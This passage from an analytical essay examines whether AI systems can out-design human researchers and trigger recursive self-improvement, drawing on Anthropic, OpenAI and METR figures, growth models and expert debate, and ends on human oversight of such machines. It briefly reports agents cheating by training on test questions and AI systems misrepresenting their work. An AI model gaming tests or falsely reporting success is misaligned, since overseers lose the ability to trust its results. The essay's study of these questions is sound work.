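The judges should compare the finished models mainly on how well they do AI research. A machine reaches the full design threshold if it beats an organisation without help. Testing for this with full-size models would be expensive and dangerous, so a company would probably start with small models on isolated computers. The answer would be rough, because methods that help small networks don't always help large ones.

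### The share of the work that machines do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code until early 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. These figures are the share of lines added to the company's main software that Anthropic can trace to Claude. They exclude scripts and experimental code, and other programs wrote some of the remaining lines. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said Claude's share of September's code contributions was over 90 percent.

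Claude leads much less of the research, but that share has also grown quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which could inflate the figure if those models score each other's work too highly.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. But more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

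OpenAI's November follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents finished research tasks by themselves. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so improvements in the models may not account for the whole rise.

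The success rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Tasks that agents finished by themselves |
|---|---|
| Watching a training run for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting a training run | 35% |
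| Making environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents do badly at one kind of coding, yet Claude writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code. These results come from different companies and also measure different things. If an agent writes 95 lines and an engineer has to write the other five, the agent has written 95 percent of the code but has not finished the task by itself.

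### Why writing the code is not designing the successor

For decades, programs called compilers have translated the code people write into the instructions computers follow. Compilers produce nearly all of those instructions, but nobody thinks they design the software, because people decide what it should do. AI agents do far more, since an engineer can describe a problem and leave the agent to find the solution, but somebody still has to decide which problems are worth solving.

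OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. A count of code mainly measures the building phase. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text OpenAI's agents produced. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence even when the project's code runs to thousands of lines.

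A better way to find out who designs the models is to ask where the main ideas came from. OpenAI did this for two recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

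People may exaggerate their own part in a discovery, so AI's contribution could be larger than reported. Still, these answers suggest that by November AI had begun to help design its successors but was not yet the main designer.

Code counts also exaggerate how much faster research has become. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company itself thinks almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) modelled what an eightfold rise would mean for a researcher's work as a whole. In the simplest version of the model, if researchers used to spend a fraction c of their time coding and their code output rises M times, then

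total research output rises by M to the power c

If researchers used to spend 40 percent of their time coding, an eightfold rise in code gives about 2.3 times as much research (8^0.4). If they spent 20 percent, it gives only about 1.5 times as much. The rest of their work takes as long as it did before.

Anthropic replies that choosing research directions may matter less than people think. Big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If this is right, an AI with mediocre judgement could still out-design people by running far more experiments. But computing power is scarce, so an AI that chooses experiments badly may use it up before finding the good ones.

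### Contests between machines and researchers

Anthropic gives each new model the same piece of code, which trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The comparison with people is fair, but the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so nobody should expect a 52-fold improvement in real training.

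In a harder contest, also in April, AI agents worked on an open problem in safety research, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

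In the same month, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. This is only one engineer's estimate, and the work involved fixing software rather than doing research.

Some tests measure how well one AI can train another. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents ten hours on a single chip to turn small, raw models into useful ones. The best agent's models scored 23 percent on average, compared with 51 percent for versions the models' developers made with far more resources. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. Stronger agents have appeared since these early 2026 results.

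The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and academic researchers described in *Nature* in March 2026, covers more of the research process. It generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, one of which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and a paper can pass review without improving any AI system.

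METR's time horizon tracks progress across many tasks, measuring each task's length by how long it takes people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software work with answers that a program can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

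Ramez Naam, who has long doubted that a singularity is close, thinks such figures mislead people about how useful AI is in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts based on METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's data support him on the size of the gap. If agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, their time horizon on that work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Part of the difference arises because METR reports how the best models do on clearly described problems, whereas researchers often give agents vague requests that depend on unwritten facts. But a company designing a successor faces vague problems too, so OpenAI's figure is the better guide to how much of the job an AI could do alone today.

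### Choosing what is worth doing

The best evidence that people still outperform AI is in research judgement, which researchers often call taste. Infobae reported that some OpenAI researchers said in November that agents still lacked it and produced "AI slop", low-quality work that people had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. According to iXBT, staff also considered themselves better than AI at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Anthropic likewise reported large gaps between Claude and people in choosing which goals to pursue.

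Most of this is opinion from people who were judging a possible replacement for themselves. But the companies sell these agents, so they have little reason to understate what the agents can do.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a project. It asked its models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how the project turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

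If a fraction w of a researcher's choices are bad, the two results imply that the judge would prefer the model's suggestion in 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) of cases. Following the model becomes the better policy when this passes one half, which happens only if w is above 68 percent. Few good researchers choose badly that often, so on these figures an AI is more useful for a second opinion than for making the decisions.

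Models do better when the judgement has a checkable answer. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI predicts more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. This may be because a model can learn from thousands of past experiments which changes helped, whereas finding out whether a whole line of research was worth starting may take years.

The same difference appears in the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can train models on them directly. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. METR's November report found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so this weakness may not last.

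AI researchers also have to work out why something went wrong and report their findings honestly. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable time to correct.

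Such errors are especially harmful in long projects. Suppose an AI wrongly reports success on 3 percent of the steps in a project and nobody checks. After 20 steps, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one result is false, and every later step may depend on it. An AI could be better than people at each step and still design a worse successor than they would, unless it caught its own mistakes.

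### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's speed

If AI were close to out-designing people, we would expect the companies using it to be improving their models faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines whether this was happening at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 members of staff.

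METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The most specific evidence, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's combined index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

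METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of it. For example, if the company's pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have reached 1.2 without it.

Toby Ord thought the test scores supported a smaller speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had removed from the public version.

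That reply may be correct, but outsiders can't check it. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but with the redactions the public has to rely on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

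The change looks smaller in OpenAI's figures. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to iXBT. That is only 17 percent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ, so this doesn't refute METR, but it leaves open the possibility that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

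Staff surveys give much higher numbers. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed out that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

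Even if the answers were accurate, making each researcher faster would not speed up the company as much, because experiments still take time and compute. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the individual gain it then observed. Redwood Research disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that making researchers 40 times faster would far more than double the pace. If METR is right, progress doubled at a self-reported gain of only 12 times, so Redwood was closer than Anthropic.

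A doubling is good evidence that people with AI can outdo people without it, but it is little help in judging whether AI could do the work alone, because a very good assistant could have the same effect. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than from fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

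### When machines might pass the threshold

On 4 May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, according to the investment site Futunn. In the essay on Claude's contribution that he co-wrote a month later, the term means an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. An AI could meet this definition before it reaches the design threshold, because it might build a successor without help but do it worse than people would.

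OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

Some forecasters shortened their timelines considerably after METR's assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, so his estimate implies at least the same chance that AI will out-design people by then.

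Estimates of when Claude will lead nearly all research depend heavily on the curve used to extrapolate its share. A straight line through 1 percent in March 2026 and 26 percent in August would reach 100 percent in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, the usual pattern for the spread of a new technology, would pass 90 percent by January 2027. Both calculations assume the remaining work is like the work Claude has already taken over, but companies tend to hand over the easiest tasks first.

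If AI learns judgement slowly, Claude's share could rise quickly and then stop well short of 100 percent. Naam's comparison with real work and Claude's poor record against researchers who had already chosen well are both good reasons to expect the later dates. But AI had no credited part in the central pretraining ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and some part in those behind GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. One of the OpenAI researchers in the November report thought people were still better at choosing ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

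## Whether better designers keep producing better designers

Machines that pass the design threshold might improve AI faster and faster, or they might get stuck after one slightly better generation. The outcome depends on whether each improvement adds enough research ability to find the next one, which will usually be harder.

### How to tell whether the loop speeds up

The loop works by enlarging the research workforce. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about half a million tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If an AI as good as a top researcher needed no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a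 factor of ten.

Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, and its software has just become twice as efficient. Suppose also that λ, which measures how much extra researchers add, is 0.8, and β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is 0.5.

1. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Because some of them duplicate one another's work, they get only 1.74 times as much done (2 to the power λ).
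3. The easiest ideas have gone, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much work as the last (2 to the power β).
4. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41/1.74, or 81 percent, of the time.

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. Each doubling takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, the same time when r is exactly 1, and more time when r is below 1. In the example, r is 1.6.

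This is equivalent to the growth exponent, q, being above 1, since q is 1 + λ − β when AI does all the research. When people do all the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so q is only 1 − β. That is why human research has usually needed a growing workforce to keep a steady pace.

In the standard model of research, better software counts as more researchers. That is reasonable when the software becomes cheaper to run. When it becomes more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain is equivalent to a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable.

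### What the history of AI suggests about r

In past research by people, r is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers in each subfield as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the software improved.

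The central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include many values at which the loop would die out.

Counting papers on language misses a lot of the relevant research. The transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method using OpenAI's growth. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language models about threefold. With compute given two thirds of the weight, these figures put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

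Chan and colleagues used the first set of estimates to work out how fast an explosion might be. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months through better software, so nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that would take a year at the starting rate would take about five weeks. If the growth equation still held, efficiency would become infinite less than two months later, so the equation must stop being accurate before that.

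The result is very different if λ is lower. If λ were 0.73, r would be about 0.72, close to the bottom of one of the intervals, and each doubling would take 21 percent longer than the last. Nine doublings would take more than eight years.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Nine doublings take | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% less time | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
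| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 13% less time | 25 months | 3.4 times as fast |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 | The same time | 3.4 years | Unchanged |
| 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 21% more time | 8.3 years | About a sixth as fast |

The second row has the same r as the first but a much slower explosion. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic, but hope that the data give a better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone. If they are right, we may be able to use r to judge whether progress would accelerate, but we shouldn't treat 17 months as a forecast.

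All four rows also start at today's pace, although replacing thousands of people with millions of machines would probably cause an immediate jump. If that jump made progress ten times as fast, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. Even in the last row, nine doublings would take only ten months, though by then progress would have slowed to less than twice today's pace. A loop that eventually slows down could therefore still produce, in its first year, more than three years of progress at today's pace.

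### Ideas get harder to find

Most fields of research have needed more and more effort to keep progressing at the same rate. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the example of computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept pace with Moore's law only by spending far more on research. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

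Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, so machine researchers will face it too. He is right, but β already measures it. The loop can still speed up if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and AI is unusual because its own progress enlarges the workforce.

The improvements that AI can find most easily may run out especially quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and has so far taken the low-hanging ones. A burst of improvements after a company first uses such agents is therefore weak evidence about r, because the next improvements may be too hard for the agents to find.

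But most estimates of r leave out areas of progress such as the training that follows the main run and better tools for AI agents. Including these could raise the estimates. Whatever r is today, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Experiments need computing

Adding AI researchers doesn't add chips for their experiments. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If millions of AI researchers had to share today's chips, most might spend their time waiting.

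Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more research labour can make up for less compute to run experiments. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they ignored the size of the leading AI systems, labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with those systems, the two appeared to be strong complements, so that more of one was little use without more of the other.

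The second result would rule out an explosion driven by software alone, and even a milder version probably would. Ho and Whitfill considered a case in which extra labour always helps, but compute accounts for two thirds of research output. With a fixed stock of chips, their estimates of r must then be divided by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6.

One reply, made in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so researchers could keep speeding them up. This works if small experiments remain informative, but not if an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. In that case, the same algorithms would also let the company train the equivalent of a larger model, and the experiments would have to grow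 to match.

Evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Researchers have predicted the performance of large models from very small ones. But the transformer helps much more at large scale than at small scale, so a team that tested it only on tiny networks might have missed how good it was. One analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If some of the progress depended on growing compute, past estimates of r are too high for a world where compute stands still.

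A bottleneck may also take effect only once progress is much faster than it is today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an economic formula in which labour and compute are moderately strong complements. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That limit would prevent a mathematical singularity, but a year of software progress at today's rate would take about 12 days.

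### Data, and the jobs machines can't do

AI systems learn from data, and the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also be unable to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Developers have worked around this in mathematics and programming by training models on problems whose answers can be checked, and much AI research can be checked in the same way.

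The loop of AI designing better AI could produce an uneven intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. Machines could therefore keep getting better at designing AI while a shortage of real-world data held them back in medicine.

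Progress in AI research may depend on the tasks that machines are slowest to master. If two processes use equal amounts of computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the system becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this gain a "growth spurt" because it stops when the other process accounts for nearly all the computing.

Chan and colleagues report that Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek found in 2026 that an explosion is possible even when some research tasks resist automation, provided that automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research. Their paper *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also suggests that abundant machine intelligence could boost other technologies and the production of goods. Greater wealth could then pay for more chips and data, though this wider loop would take longer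 than rewriting software.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made the most careful attempt to include hard-to-automate tasks in an estimate. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thought this implausible and replaced the model's single workforce with a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. In this version, AI progress makes AI labour cheaper on the tasks AI can already do and also lets AI do more of the tasks.

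Neither effect is enough by itself. If AI could do half of all research tasks for free, people would concentrate on the other half, but under Tadepalli's assumptions research output could rise only about sixfold. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, output could rise at most about 370-fold. Thorstad's version of the argument gives a lower limit. He points out that if nine tenths of an algorithm becomes instant, the whole runs only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Tadepalli's limit is higher because he assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for a lack of work on another.

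An explosion in this model requires the returns on capability and the returns on efficiency to both be above 1. Tadepalli estimated the returns on capability at 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the returns on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). He then ran simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them.

The 49 percent figure shouldn't be read as the chance of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would lower the figure. It also assumes that AI will keep taking over tasks at the rate implied by METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software problems with clear answers. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. This finding is more useful because it suggests that people who expect machines' lack of research taste to stop the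 loop may be worrying about the wrong obstacle.

### Training runs take months

The longest step in making a new AI system is usually the main training run, which can take three months or more. Ord's theorem implies that a minimum generation time prevents a mathematical singularity. It could also make the 17-month calculation wrong long before any singularity, because that calculation assumes the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, less than a long training run, and the ninth about two weeks.

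Developers might keep up by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by using better algorithms to reach a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either method can go. A company that uses each gain in efficiency to train faster gives up the better model it could have trained in the original time.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

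Chan and colleagues' calculation assumes that AI has taken over all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the present mixture of people and machines has reached a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up without more people or compute. They multiplied three numbers:

- how much software efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort, which they put at 1
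- how much research effort increases when AI becomes one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- how many points AI gains when its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at 6.5

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. This requires each extra point to increase research effort by about 15 percent.

To estimate the present figure, they spread the roughly fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 percent per point. They thought the staff had probably exaggerated the gain, so the loop seemed too weak to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

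By October, staff were reporting a twelvefold gain, three times the earlier figure. At 15 percent per point, tripling takes about eight points, which is roughly what the frontier gains in seven months. If the reports were accurate, the loop would be close to the threshold. But such polls are weak evidence, and they measure researchers' productivity, not total research effort.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed threefold a year, but other estimates go up to tenfold. At tenfold, each point would have to add only about 7 percent, so their own figure of 9 percent would mean that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. At 2.5-fold, the threshold would be 18 percent. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

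### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad argues against the view that machines' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond people's. This is a more ambitious claim than the narrow criterion. He considers it extraordinary and thinks it needs much better evidence than a demonstration that it is physically possible.

Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis especially thin. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person, and suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when none of the easy discoveries had been made. He also points out that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

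The first objection is strong because a claim about many generations needs evidence from more than one. The second is a problem for the view that general intelligence drives the loop, but it somewhat supports the narrow criterion, which concerns only skill at design.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains. The logarithmic Elo scale partly explains this for chess and Go, but the other three examples don't have this problem.

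Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom, who gave several ways AI might improve quickly, such as reading the whole Library of Congress or running on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these could bring rapid gains for a while, but sees no reason to expect the gains to continue until AI is vastly superhuman.

The estimates of r answer Thorstad better than these scenarios do because they use data on how AI research has responded to more effort, but they still don't meet his standard. Ho and Whitfill warn that economists developed the model for economies growing by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the workforce many times over. With enough researchers, the model predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries have to come one after another. So Thorstad can reasonably doubt an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude.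 But his arguments are much weaker against a burst of nine doublings, which would be enough to overwhelm most institutions.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is already improving itself, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he argues that a runaway loop requires models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency along the way.

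He expects losses for three main reasons. AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Each additional agent helps less, because similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. And people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Lambert illustrates the second problem with a researcher who manages AI agents. Three or four agents help a great deal, and some people can find useful work for 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 good tasks every day. One reader of Interconnects asked whether such friction is permanent or only today's bottleneck. The question matters here because an AI that could assign tasks well would remove the human manager's limit. Lambert thinks the models will soon have the same problem, and they might, if the shortage is of good ideas rather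 than managers.

Another commenter on Interconnects, who expects a rapid explosion, started by estimating that once AI was superhuman at coding, people would need perhaps five years to automate the rest of AI research without its help, and presumably less with it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks narrow skills won't lead to broader automation, but it doesn't show that the losses will be small once the whole job is automated.

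Events since March fit parts of both views. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by October, which is hard to describe as linear. But Lambert also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, as companies used AI to collect the easy gains, and we can't tell from one doubling whether another will follow.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers found them through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

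Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for machines.

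The sharpest split was between company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, and academics, who more often thought it would take new breakthroughs. One former company researcher said that people in the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot. Company researchers acknowledged that strong believers often leave academia to join them. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors.

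These counts are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The interviewers invited 182 people, and about six in seven did not take part. Those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from 2026. They are more useful for showing why people hold their views, and both sides gave reasons that an experiment could test.

### The experiment that would settle most

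Tadepalli calculated that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in his model, compared with 24 percent for learning everything else. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but happened 85 percent of the time in the fastest fifth. AI companies could supply much of the information about this rate now by publishing how much compute they used to train each model.

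That would still not show whether progress could continue without more compute, which his model doesn't address. The best test would be an experiment that both Ho and Whitfill and Cunningham and colleagues have suggested in some form. A company would give research teams different amounts of labour and compute at random, then measure how much each team improved a model. Four groups would be enough to start with:

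| Group | Labour | Compute | Progress if compute has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal | 1 |
| 2 | Double | Normal | 1.26 |
| 3 | Normal | Double | 1.59 |
| 4 | Double | Double | 2 |

For simplicity, the last column assumes that doubling both inputs doubles progress. If the second group did almost as well as the fourth, a shortage of chips would not stop the loop. If it did no better than the first, millions of AI researchers would be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would reduce the cost and also test AI researchers, the kind that matter here.

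The teams would also have to try their best ideas on much larger models to find out whether small experiments are a reliable guide. Only a few companies have enough chips for that, and they would have to divert some from developing their next model.

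## When humans could step back

When Good wrote of "the last invention that man need ever make", he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave this out, as the writer James Barrat complained in an extract on Gizmodo. The condition changes the meaning a good deal, because it shows that Good expected people to stop inventing but stay in charge, and to learn from the machine how to do so.

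People can rely on a machine's instructions for controlling it if those instructions are easier to check than to invent. People can test a new lock by trying to pick it, even if they could never have designed it. But if nobody can check the instructions, people have to trust the machine before they have any means of controlling it.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good imagined human scientists taking "a back seat" while machines worked on the hardest problems. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine and that the United Nations should control it, so people would stay in charge even after handing over the research.

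### Four roles

Stepping back can mean giving up any of four roles: doing the design work, choosing its direction, checking the results, or holding the power to stop it. A client who hires an architect to design a house gives up only the design work. The architect is far better at designing houses, but the client still decides what to build and can dismiss the architect, and an inspector checks the result.

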